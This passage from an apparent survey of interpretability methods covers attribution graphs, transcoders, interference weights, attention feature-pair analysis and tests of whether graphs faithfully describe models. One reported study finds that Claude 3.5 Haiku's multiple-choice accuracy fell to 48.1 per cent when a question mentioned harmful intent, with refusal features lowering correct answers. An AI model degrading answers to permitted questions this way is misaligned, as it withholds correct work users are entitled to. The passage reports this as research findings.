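A high score also doesn't show that the original model works as the graph describes. The replacement score measures how much of the influence passes through features, and it can fall even as the replacement model's predictions get closer to the original's. When Shabalin and colleagues fine-tuned a set of transcoders for GPT-2 to bring the predictions closer, the KL divergence between them fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

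Some graphs are unreadable because error nodes dominate them. In one case, a request for malicious software was written with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it. The graph contained features related to refusal, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what had activated those features. The dictionary's training data probably contained little text like this.

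### Reading a graph: the acronym example

Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate the method on the 18-layer model with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model can't simply have memorised the acronym.

The analyst starts at the output and works backwards along the strongest edges, which an interactive display lists for each selected node. The analyst labels the features and groups them into supernodes. The edge between two supernodes is a weighted average of the edges between their members.

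The strongest inputs to "DAG" include "say DAG" features. These receive input from features that promote acronyms with particular letters in particular positions. "Say D_" means a D in first position, "say _A" means an A in second, and "say DA_" means both. The "say D_" supernode contains six features, and "say _A" contains one.

These features are active on the last token of the prompt, but their inputs come from earlier tokens. Features on the word "Digital" have positive edges to "say D_", and features on "Analytics" have positive edges to "say _A". These edges represent attention heads copying information from each word to the end of the prompt, where the features that promote letters respond to it. "Group" has a similar path, so the graph has three main paths, one for each word that supplies a letter, and they meet at "DAG".

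The graph also has direct edges from the words to the output, where attention heads copy information that raises the logit of "DAG" without involving any further feature. Other features, for being inside an acronym and for an N at the start of one, also promote "DAG", which makes sense because the correct output depends on being inside an acronym whose N is already written.

The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that it mainly affects where the attention heads attend, which a graph with frozen attention can't show. A node with little influence in the graph may therefore still affect the model's output.

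This reading of the graph leads to predictions that an analyst can test. For example, suppressing the "Digital" features should weaken "say D_" and "say DA_" but leave "say _A" mostly intact.

The simplified diagram shows only a small part of the graph, chosen by the analyst, because even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Ameisen and colleagues did not score their diagrams for completeness because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that detect that a sum is a maths problem. A graph's scores therefore don't apply to the diagram drawn from it.

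### Global weights

In another part of the joint report, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen compare an attribution graph to an execution trace, a record of what a program did on one run. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. To find a more general rule, an analyst can compare many graphs or look for feature-to-feature connections that are the same on every prompt.

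Transcoders provide such connections, called global or virtual weights. For two features on the same token, the virtual weight is the edge formula without the activation and without attention:

*V*_st = (Σ_ℓ *d*_s,ℓ) · *e*_t

In the earlier example, the virtual weight is 0.6 from A to T and 0.7 from B to T. B therefore has the stronger connection, although A had the larger edge on that prompt because A was more active. Connections between different tokens have no equally simple global weight, because they depend on attention patterns.

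Many of the largest virtual weights make no sense, which limits their use as a complete wiring diagram for the features. When Ameisen and colleagues looked up the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many led to features with no clear relation to games. They attribute this to interference. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their vectors can't all be perpendicular, and almost every pair has some weight between them. A large weight between two features may have no effect on what the model does if the two are never active together.

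To see how common this is, the researchers sampled 1,000 features and compared their virtual weights with their activations over about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together. That suggests interference but doesn't prove it, since the connections might matter on rare text outside the sample.

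One remedy is to scale each weight by how active the source is when the target is active:

adjusted weight = *V*_st × (average of *a*_s *a*_t) / (average of *a*_t)

If the source is never active together with the target, the result is zero. If the source always has an activation of 3 when the target is active, a virtual weight of 0.5 becomes 1.5. For the game feature, many more of the top connections made sense after this adjustment. But it can also rank a very small weight highly just because the two features are often active together. And if a source reliably switches the target off, the two are never active together, so an important inhibitory connection gets a score of zero.

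The other remedy is to study a narrow task. For two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features of Claude 3.5 Haiku that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 possible sums. Most connections between these features were interpretable. The weights showed, for instance, that features for the approximate size of the two numbers directly promote answers in the matching range. For most other subjects, the researchers found the global connections difficult to understand.

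### Interference weights in a one-layer model

Turner, Wu and Batson tested the idea of interference directly in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026). They define interference weights as connections between interpretable units that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Their transformer has one layer, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. They trained a transcoder with 4,096 features on its MLP layer, then calculated every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and outputs. This turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights.

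The expansion shows why interference is hard to avoid. The direct connections between input and output tokens alone make up 4,096 × 4,096 (about 16.8 million) virtual weights. These all come from two matrices with about 2.1 million numbers in total, so training can't set each weight separately. A change that improves one connection will also alter many others.

One of the model's tokens is "IN", which is followed by "E" in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". The largest direct weight from "IN" to an output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. This is a clear case of interference, and it doesn't depend on the quality of the transcoder, because the weight connects two tokens.

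Turner and colleagues used two measures to find such weights. Helpfulness is the average increase in the model's prediction loss when they remove the weight. It is negative for a harmful weight, and expensive to calculate. Effectiveness is a cheaper estimate of how much the weight changes the output at all, for better or worse. For a weight *w* to an output token,

effectiveness = ½ *w*² × average of [*s*² *p*(1 − *p*)]

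Here *s* is the source's activation and *p* is the probability the model assigns to the output token. A large weight has little effect if the token is very unlikely. When *s* is 1, a weight of 2 to a token with probability 0.0001 contributes about 0.0002, while a weight of 1 to a token with probability 0.3 contributes 0.105.

The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness moved it far down the list and put "T" and "E", both plausible continuations, at the top. But the largest virtual weights were helpful for a feature that responds to Chinese text, where they promoted parts of Chinese characters.

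Sorting by effectiveness didn't remove all the interference, either. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective were overwhelmingly helpful, and the best of them were at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. But in the middle of the range, helpful and harmful weights were mixed.

The researchers then tried to simplify the whole model by removing the least effective virtual weights. Removing 70 per cent of them raised the loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38, and removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.07. But the remaining 15 per cent still amounted to about 50 million weights, roughly 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Keeping only 1 per cent, close to the original number of parameters, badly damaged performance.

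A better way of ranking the weights probably wouldn't solve this. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, nearly half were helpful on average, though many only slightly. Keeping 90 per cent of the total helpfulness would take about 2.4 per cent of the weights, and keeping 99 per cent would take 13.6 per cent. These estimates ignore the effects of removing many weights at once. Turner and colleagues conclude that a readable global description will need better units, for example ones that group tokens by language or part of speech.

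Researchers originally studied one prompt at a time to avoid interference weights. An attribution graph leaves out every connection between features that aren't active together, which removes a lot of interference without any ranking. It can't remove interference between features that are active on the same prompt. An edge produced by this interference has a real effect on that prompt, but it may result from limited space in the residual stream rather than from anything useful the model has learned.

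## Explaining why attention looks where it does

An attribution graph takes the original model's attention patterns as given, so it leaves out how those patterns were computed. For some prompts, that is most of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues found two clear cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku where attribution graphs fail for this reason.

In one example, the prompt's first sentence is about how much the narrator loved visiting Aunt Sally. The second breaks off after "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model continues it with "Sally". The graph shows a strong edge from the features on the earlier "Sally" to the output so, unsurprisingly, the model copied the name from earlier in the text. The graph doesn't show why the attention heads attended to "Sally" rather than "visiting" or "sad".

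The other prompt was a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The model answered "B", and the graph shows an edge from the "B" in the question to the "B" in the answer. The graph doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year, which is the step the analyst cares about.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

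A head computes a score for every token it could attend to. The softmax function then turns the scores into the attention pattern by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing by the total. The token that is looking supplies the query, and the token it might look at supplies the key. Leaving aside normalisation and a constant scaling factor, the score is

score = *x*_q · *W x*_k

where *x*_q and *x*_k are the residual stream vectors at the two tokens and *W* combines the head's query and key weights.

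Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the fact that this formula is linear in each of the two vectors. If a dictionary writes each vector as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features, one at each token:

score = Σ_i Σ_j *a*_i *a*_j (*v*_i · *W v*_j) + terms with offsets and errors

Here *i* indexes the features active on the query token and *j* indexes those active on the key token. The *a*'s are activations and the *v*'s are decoder columns. The sum equals the real score exactly because it includes the part of each vector that the dictionary doesn't reconstruct.

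Some invented numbers for the Aunt Sally prompt show how this works. The query token is the second "Aunt", where an "Aunt" feature has an activation of 2. The key token is "Sally", where a feature for names of aunts and uncles has an activation of 3 and a feature for first names has an activation of 2. The query side also has a constant offset, which counts as an activation of 1.

| Query side | Aunt's or uncle's name (3) | First name (2) |
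|---|---|---|
| "Aunt" (2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 |
| Constant offset (1) | 1 × 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 | 1 × 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 |

The total score for "Sally" is 5.0, and most of it comes from a single pair. If the only other candidate is "visiting", with a score of 2, "Sally" gets 95 per cent of the attention. Without the feature for aunts' and uncles' names, "Sally" would score 1.4 and get 35 per cent.

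The decomposition in the table explains the score of one token, but each token's share of the attention depends on how all the scores compare. If "visiting" had a score of 7, "Sally" would get only 12 per cent of the attention, even though every number in the table would be the same.

### Assigning edges to heads

The analyst needs to know which of a model's hundreds of heads carried a particular edge. This is hard in a transcoder graph, where an edge can pass through a chain of heads in successive layers. If there are five layers between two features and each has 10 heads, a path has 11 options at each layer, since it can go through any one head or bypass that layer's heads. That gives 11⁵, or about 161,000, possible paths.

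Kamath and colleagues avoid the chains by putting features at every layer. They train SAEs on the residual stream after each layer and draw edges only between adjacent layers. Each edge then has a part that passes through attention, a part that passes through the MLP and a part that stays in the residual stream. The attention part is a sum over heads:

Σ_h *a*_s *a*_t (*v*_t · *O*_h *V*_h *v*_s) × attention_h

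The subscripts *s* and *t* stand for the source and target features, *O*_h *V*_h is the head's output-value map, and attention_h is the proportion of the head's attention that goes to the source token. Each term is one head's loading on the edge. Suppose *a*_s *a*_t is 2. A head with an output-value term of 0.5 and an attention of 0.9 has a loading of 0.9. A second head with an output-value term of 1 but an attention of only 0.1 has a loading of 0.2. The analyst would therefore look at the first head's feature pairs.

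As a result, the edges through MLP layers are no longer linear, so they may describe only the prompt being studied, which is the problem transcoders were supposed to solve. Kamath and colleagues also tried two designs that keep the transcoders and add learned features for attention. Those designs accumulated more error from layer to layer, and error nodes dominated the graphs.

### Results on induction and multiple choice

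Completing "Aunt" with "Sally" is an example of induction, in which a model finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that some attention heads specialise in this. The feature pairs also show what those heads match on.

In Haiku, the heads that copied "Sally" attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. This required the model to have already marked "Sally" as an aunt's name, which another group of heads did earlier. Those heads attended from "Sally" to the "Aunt" just before it, because features for first names on the query side matched features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." on the key side.

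Kamath and colleagues tested this by removing the aunt-or-uncle features from only the keys of the heads with high loadings (roughly 3 to 10 per cent of all heads). The heads could still have copied "Sally", because the edit didn't change what they copy, but the model stopped predicting it and predicted generic aunt names instead. This is good evidence that the features direct the attention.

An attention head can also match more than one pair of features at once. When the aunt is called "Mary Sue" and the prompt ends in "Aunt Mary", a feature for "Mary" matches a feature for the token after "Mary", and features for the names of aunts and uncles match each other. The cross terms between these pairs are weak, so the head is making at least two independent comparisons.

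On the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads attend to tokens with "correct answer" features. The query-side offset always increases attention to such tokens, and features for being about to answer a multiple-choice question increase it further. The researchers suppressed the "correct answer" features on option B, and in some runs also added them to A or C. They report that the effects on the model's answer supported this account. But they couldn't work out how the model computes the "correct answer" features. Features for 1945 and for the end of the war seem to contribute, and error nodes hide the rest.

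A larger multiple-choice experiment gives some idea of how well the approach works beyond single prompts. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), gave Haiku 129 questions with two options each. It answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement that the user meant to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent. In the feature pairs, harm-detection features on the key side interacted with refusal features on the query side and lowered the correct answer's attention score, which may explain the drop. Suppressing a single refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93 per cent. They present this work as preliminary, but a prediction that holds across 129 questions is better evidence for the approach than a good explanation of one more prompt.

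### When only the heads differ

Sometimes the loadings matter more than the features. When asked whether a banana is yellow, Haiku answers "Yes", and when asked whether it is red, it answers "No". Kamath and colleagues traced both answers back to features on "banana", but the differences between those features didn't explain the different answers. The two cases differed in which heads carried the edges.

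One group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another does so when they clash. In the first group, the pair of "yellow" and "banana" features raises the attention score, and the pair of "red" and "banana" features lowers it. In the second group, these effects are reversed. Weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". An ordinary attribution graph would hide the distinction between the groups because it adds up the contributions of all heads.

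The researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence that it did. The same heads seem to check sums. For 18 + 5 = 23, they respond to the match between the 5 and the difference between 18 and 23.

### Too many pairs, and heads with several jobs

The number of feature pairs for two tokens is the number of active features on one multiplied by the number on the other. If each token has 100 active features, one head has 10,000 feature pairs for each pair of tokens. A prompt of 100 tokens has 5,050 pairs of tokens, counting each token with itself, so the head has about 50 million feature pairs. Analysts therefore look only at the largest contributions for a few pairs of tokens, or add up each feature's contributions over all its partners. Adding them up shortens the list but can hide structure.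 In the "Mary Sue" example, the totals alone wouldn't show that the head makes two separate comparisons.

Competition between tokens is harder to handle. A head could follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" just by scoring A higher, and someone studying only B's score would miss the rule. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the other tokens' scores, including negative contributions, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) partly addresses this by classifying features by how they distribute attention after the softmax rather than by their raw scores.

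Many models use rotary embeddings, which make *W* depend on the distance between the two tokens, so some of the score may come from position rather than from the features. If a text mentions several aunts, for example, the heads ought to prefer the most recent one. Kamath and colleagues left open how position affects the score.

A head may also do several unrelated things. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for studying heads across ordinary text, describes a head in Haiku that was already known to help measure line width. The head also links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words. Feature pairs explain individual cases of the year behaviour well, but they don't give the general rule. When the researchers tried one year after another, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither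 the attention patterns nor the feature pairs had revealed.

The opposite problem is that one function may be spread over several heads. Luger and colleagues suspect this happens, but have no confirmed example in a real language model. In the Aunt Sally experiment, the researchers had to change many heads at once, probably because of backup heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. This result is easy to confuse with a divided function, but a model can have backup heads without dividing any one function among them.

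Feature pairs can still explain attention that makes no sense from the text alone. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". The top pair was an Ivory Coast feature and a Zambian feature that an earlier head had put on "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The head seems to respond to places that don't belong together, though the researchers think this is only part of what it does.

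### Learned features for attention layers

Several groups have tried to do for attention layers what transcoders do for MLP layers. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the outputs of attention layers in models with up to 2 billion parameters. They found interpretable features, including some for induction. These features describe what information the layer moved, but they don't explain why it attended where it did.

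Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, learns its own attention patterns. It replaces a layer's heads with a large set of small ones, only a few of which are active at a time. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) used Lorsa and transcoders to replace all the attention and MLP layers of a two-layer model. The resulting graph showed induction, but the model was too small to show much else. Lorsa also left many of its parameters unused, which *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) traces partly to random initialisation. Starting each group of Lorsa heads from the weights and active directions of an original head sharply reduced the number of unused parameters. The website Neuronpedia now offers graphs with Lorsa nodes for Qwen3-1.7B, and lists the feature pairs that made each node attend where it did.

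Luger and colleagues see a problem with this whole family of methods. Each learned feature writes in a single direction, but copying needs many directions because the head must be able to copy any token. The dictionary therefore splits this single behaviour into many features, while the part that determines where to attend remains as complicated as before.

Other researchers work on that part directly. In November 2026, nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, described separate query and key transcoders for every layer of GPT-2. Both read the normalised residual stream. For each head, the query transcoder predicts the query as an offset plus Σ *a*_i *u*_i, and the key transcoder predicts the key as an offset plus Σ *a*_j *w*_j. The predicted score is the dot product of the two, divided by 8, so each pair of features contributes

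*a*_i *a*_j (*u*_i · *w*_j) / 8

The heads in a layer share the same activations, but each has its own vectors *u* and *w*. About 10 to 20 features are active per token, so there are 100 to 400 feature pairs for each pair of tokens, far fewer than the 10,000 in the earlier example. Additional transcoders replace the value part of attention and the MLP layers.

Most tokens have such low scores that they get almost no attention, whether the score is −5 or −10. *Decomposing the qk circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary* points out that a dictionary trained to reproduce queries and keys accurately will waste capacity on these differences. Training it to reproduce the attention pattern instead avoids this problem. As with MLP transcoders, a good match doesn't show that the head uses the learned features.

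In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) look for small subspaces of queries and keys instead of single directions. A head's score is high when the query and key line up within one of these subspaces. The researchers found readable subspaces in language models, including some for categories of meaning, and attributed attention scores to them. This method may suit heads whose comparisons don't break up neatly into single directions.

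### Making attention sparse by further training

Researchers can also change the model so that there is less attention to explain. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) continued training finished models with a penalty on links between tokens, while requiring them to keep their original prediction loss. The first version of the paper reports that models with up to 1 billion parameters needed only about 0.3 per cent of their attention links. A later version reports about 0.4 per cent for models with up to 7 billion. At that rate, a head would keep on average about 20 of its 5,050 links for a 100-token prompt.

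With so few links, analysts can much more easily tell which heads carry an edge in an attribution graph. But the graph describes the retrained model, so if they want to explain the original model, they still have to check the mechanism there.

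## Testing whether a graph describes the model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, which always matches the original's output on the prompt but may compute it differently. The graph describes the original well only if the replacement is mechanistically faithful, meaning it reacts to perturbations as the original does. Researchers usually check this by perturbing the original model and seeing whether the effects match those the graph implies.

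### Right output, wrong mechanism

A transcoder can be readable and accurate on the training data but still be wrong about the steps the model uses. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares this problem to sorting algorithms, many of which produce the same list by different steps. The problem became serious with transcoders because they stand in for a computation, while an SAE only has to describe what an activation vector contains.

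Olah's example is a one-layer model that takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, using two neurons for each number: |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). A transcoder trained on varied inputs finds these same units. Olah then made 5 per cent of the training inputs identical, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an extra feature that activates on this input and outputs all three 1s at once, although the original model has no such unit. The sparsity penalty favours this shortcut because it needs only one active feature for the repeated input, while the ordinary solution needs three.

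A small change to the input reveals the difference. A simplified version of the extra feature adds the first three numbers, subtracts 2 and writes the result in all three places. For the input (1, 1, 1), it correctly writes (1, 1, 1). If the first number falls to 0.5, the original model returns (0.5, 1, 1), but the feature writes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

Training limits how far a set of transcoders can diverge from the model, because they have to reproduce the real output of every layer. Similarly, two sorting algorithms that had to agree on the contents of memory after every step would probably be the same algorithm. This constraint is weaker for a CLT, whose features still have to add up to the right output at each layer, but an early feature can supply a later layer's output without using anything the model computes in between.

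### Perturbing a feature in the original model

Ameisen and colleagues test a link in a graph as follows:

1. Choose a source feature and work out from the graph what should change downstream.
2. Run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns, along with the feature activations.
3. Choose a factor *M* and a range of layers. At each layer ℓ in the range, add (*M* − 1) × *a* × *d*_ℓ to the recorded MLP output, where *a* is the feature's activation and *d*_ℓ is the vector through which it writes to that layer.
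4. Hold the MLP outputs in the range at these edited values and let the later layers run, with the attention patterns fixed.
5. Measure the later features and the logits, and compare the changes with the prediction.

A factor of 0 ablates the feature, −1 reverses its contribution, and a factor above 1 boosts it. In the acronym example, reversing each word's features weakened the features for that word's initial. Reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened "say DA_", consistent with the graph.

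Step 4 prevents double counting. Suppose a CLT feature writes to layers 2 and 3. In the original model, the change at layer 2 may cause the change at layer 3. If the analyst added the feature's output at both layers while the model ran normally, layer 3 would receive the effect twice.

When the outputs are held fixed, features inside the range can't pass on the effects of the perturbation. The "Analytics" features act mostly through features such as "say _A", which are in layer 13 or later. Extending the range over those layers stops the perturbation from reaching the output through them, but ending the range too early leaves out part of what the "Analytics" features write. No single range captures a feature's whole effect. Iterative patching instead recalculates the features within the range, but errors build up each time the dictionary encodes and decodes the activations.

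### Choices that can flatter the result

Some of a graph's predictions are very unlikely to fail. An edge is calculated from what one feature writes and what another reads, and the intervention changes exactly what the first feature writes. With attention fixed, the second feature's input therefore has to change roughly as the edge implies. If a graph contains the chain A → B → C → output, suppressing A will weaken B almost regardless of how the model works. Checking whether C and the output also change is a more informative test.

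Analysts also have a lot of freedom in how they perturb features. Ameisen and colleagues typically change a whole supernode at once, try several layer ranges and report the one with the largest effect. Setting features to zero often doesn't change the model's answer, so they multiply their activations by negative factors instead. Suppressing "say _A" had only a minor effect on the acronym at a factor of −1, but a clear one at −5. When they add a feature that wasn't active on the prompt, they often make it much stronger than it normally gets. They suspect they need such strong interventions because each experiment captures only part of a mechanism, but strong interventions may also produce effects that never occur in normal use.

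The comparison is also lenient. It usually tests whether other supernodes and the output move in the expected direction, not by the expected amount. Fixing the attention patterns also hides any effect the perturbation would have had on where the heads attend. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their validation is very coarse. Ideally, an analyst could predict the effect of any feature at any layer on any other feature.

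Controls help show how much of a result comes from these choices. Birardi and Paulo drew their random control features from outside the labelled groups, with the same number in each layer. Mazur and colleagues built about 150 attribution graphs for their image generator and kept those that suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the later intervention succeeded. In ten of their experiments, annotators compared the original and altered images without knowing which intervention had been used, and chose from answer categories fixed in advance.

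### How accurate the predictions are

Individual tests can't show how often graphs are right, so Ameisen and colleagues also ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts. They measured how much each ablation changed the features downstream and compared this with the influence calculated from the graph. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and equals 1 when the two orders are identical, was 0.72. Few pairs of features had a large calculated influence but no real effect, or the reverse.

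The graphs are a good guide to which features matter to which others. The figure compares only rankings and ignores signs, so it doesn't show whether the graphs give the right size for an effect or correctly identify whether one feature excites or suppresses another. Some of the agreement probably comes from direct connections, which are nearly guaranteed to pass the test.

In a similar test of effects on the output, influence through all paths predicted the effects better than the direct edge alone, and the direct edge predicted them better than the feature's activation. This supports using indirect influence for pruning. Mazur and colleagues also ablated features in the original model, and found correlations of 0.66 to 0.69 between pairs of features in their image generator. A larger search that doubled the size of the pruned graphs produced the higher figure, so the extra nodes improved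 accuracy only slightly.

A harder test compares the whole internal state of the original model with that of the local replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed both models in the same way, then subtracted each model's unperturbed activations to isolate the effect. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These figures are consistent, because two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a squared difference of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. The vectors are about 37 degrees apart, so the replacement model gets the general direction of the effect right but much of the detail wrong.

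The discrepancies compound over later layers. The direction of the effect gradually becomes less accurate, and its size can become completely wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalisation causes the errors in size, since it can't dampen the effect of a perturbation that lengthens the residual stream vector.

Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better, but they don't solve this problem. Their perturbation effects were slightly less faithful in direction than those of smaller dictionaries, and less accurate in size. A claim about two features a few layers apart is therefore much safer than one about a long chain. The successful interventions on particular circuits aren't strong evidence against this, because success only required the direction of a few large effects to be right.

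Errors also accumulate without any perturbation when features replace many layers at once. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that an image-recognition model performed almost as well as the original when features replaced its late MLP layers. Performance fell when features replaced the MLPs in every layer and on every token. Results were similar for per-layer transcoders and CLTs.

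Another way to measure faithfulness is to compare Jacobians. A layer's Jacobian is a matrix that shows how much each output coordinate changes in response to a tiny change in each input coordinate, so it covers all small perturbations at once. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP. Almost all of this agreement came from features that closely resemble individual neurons, and without them the similarity was about 0.05.

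These numbers may be less bad for transcoders than they look, because 1 may not be the right target. Suppose a concept is spread over ten neurons that also help to represent other things. When the concept is active, Olah would expect the Jacobian to have one large component for that concept and nine small ones from the neurons' other roles. A good dictionary should reproduce the large component but could ignore the small ones. The Jacobian also includes directions in which the activations hardly ever vary, so the 0.3 isn't directly comparable with the 0.8 above.

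### The argument that CLTs skip steps

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, an ICML 2026 paper, argues that the sparsity penalty rewards CLTs for turning a multi-step circuit into a set of one-step shortcuts.

The incentive follows from the penalty formula. Suppose the original model computes B from A in one layer, then C from B in a later layer. A CLT that follows these steps needs two active features, one reading A and writing B, the other reading B and writing C. If each writes a vector of length 1 and the product *c* × *a* in the penalty is 1, their total penalty is 2 × tanh(1), or about 1.52. A single feature could instead read A and write B to the first layer's output and C to the second's. Its combined decoder vector has length √2, so its penalty is tanh(√2), or about 0.89. TopK limits only the number of active features, so the additional decoder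 doesn't count toward the limit.

The shortcut works only if the CLT can get from A to C in one step. To show that this can happen, the researchers built a two-layer network by hand. It takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and determines whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* also differs from *d*. The first layer has four neurons:

*e* = ReLU(*a* − *b* − 1), *f* = ReLU(*b* − *a* − 1)

*g* = ReLU(*c* − *d* − 1), *h* = ReLU(*d* − *c* − 1)

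Exactly one of *e* and *f* is 1 if *a* and *b* differ, and both are 0 if they are equal. The neurons *g* and *h* do the same for *c* and *d*. The second layer combines the results:

*i* = ReLU(*e* + *f* + *g* + *h* − 1)

The answer is 1 if the two bits in each pair differ, and 0 otherwise. A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table. Four of them each responded to one of the four inputs whose answer is 1, and wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer. A graph built from this CLT would show the inputs leading directly to the answer. If an experimenter stopped *e*, *f*, *g* and *h* from reaching the second layer, the original network could no longer do the task, but the CLT's shortcut would be unaffected. Per-layer transcoders found the correct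 two-step circuit.

A lookup table is practical only for a tiny problem. With ten pairs instead of two, 1,024 inputs would have the answer yes, and a table would need a feature for each, while the two-step solution would need only 21 neurons. The researchers accept that such shortcuts may be impractical in language models, which have a vast number of possible inputs. However, a dictionary with millions of features could still contain shortcuts for common phrases.

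They looked for signs of this in real models. In a CLT trained on GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained in a similar way had roughly equal numbers in every layer. For Gemma 2 2B, they measured how much the features in each layer contributed directly to the top output across dozens of prompts. In the CLT graphs, nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers, while in the per-layer graphs it was spread fairly evenly. But the two Gemma dictionaries came from different projects, so differences in training could explain part of the gap.

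In one case the two kinds of graph led to different explanations of the same behaviour. The MIT software licence contains a list of verbs that ends with "sell", which Gemma 2 2B completes correctly. The per-layer graph included features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these features made the model predict "selling" instead, and had a similar effect in a made-up licence. The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the CLT graph, which suggested that the model had memorised the text. The interventions are good evidence that the grammatical features matter. But a dictionary can miss a feature for many reasons, so one missing feature doesn't prove a general bias, and nobody knows the model's true circuit for this prompt.

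Other evidence is mixed. In the CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained on Qwen3-8B-Base, layer 3 averaged 13.8 active features, almost as many as the layer with the most (14.4), although layer 3's output was much easier to reconstruct. They consider this consistent with early features being able to write to later layers with little extra penalty. But the middle layers still had many active features, so the CLT hadn't moved most of its computation to the early layers. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that in two other open CLTs, features that more closely resembled neurons wrote less to later layers. That might mean the connections across layers are unfaithful, but the paper calls the result preliminary.

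Direct perturbation tests haven't shown a clear disadvantage for CLTs. When Ameisen and colleagues compared them with per-layer transcoders, the directions of the effects were about equally accurate for both. Per-layer transcoders had less error one layer after the perturbation, but with the largest dictionaries, their error grew slightly faster over later layers. These averages could still hide a problem that affects only circuits with several steps.

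Merging layers is sometimes correct. The residual stream vector often grows rapidly from layer to layer, so a model has to keep strengthening any information that it will need later. A chain of Copenhagen features may just be the model strengthening the same information at each layer. Merging the chain into one feature also reduces the risk that a single missing feature stops the analyst from tracing it further back. But merging may hide a real interaction, such as the mutual reinforcement between Copenhagen and Denmark features that appeared only in the per-layer graph.

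An analyst can try to distinguish the two cases by blocking what one layer passes to the next. The behaviour should largely persist if the layers only reinforce the same information, but fail if the later layer depends on an intermediate result. This test is easy in the toy network, where every quantity has its own direction, but much harder in a language model.

### Error nodes and inactive features

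A graph can also fail because it leaves out the relevant part of the computation. In the scrambled malware request, error nodes hid almost all of the computation on the scrambled words. An analyst could still confirm by intervention that the refusal features caused the refusal, but could not find out how the model recognised the request. The local replacement model also treats errors as constants, so they stay fixed under perturbations, while the missing computation may change in the original model.

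This is an extreme example, but replacement scores of around 0.6 mean that errors matter in ordinary graphs as well. Mazur and colleagues separate the errors made by the transcoders from those caused by stopping the search early. A larger search can reduce the errors from stopping early, but reducing the transcoders' errors requires better transcoders.

Another limitation of attribution graphs is that they normally leave out inactive features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names and questions with known answers suppress "can't answer" features. If the model invents an answer about someone it knows little about, this may be partly because something suppressed the "can't answer" features.

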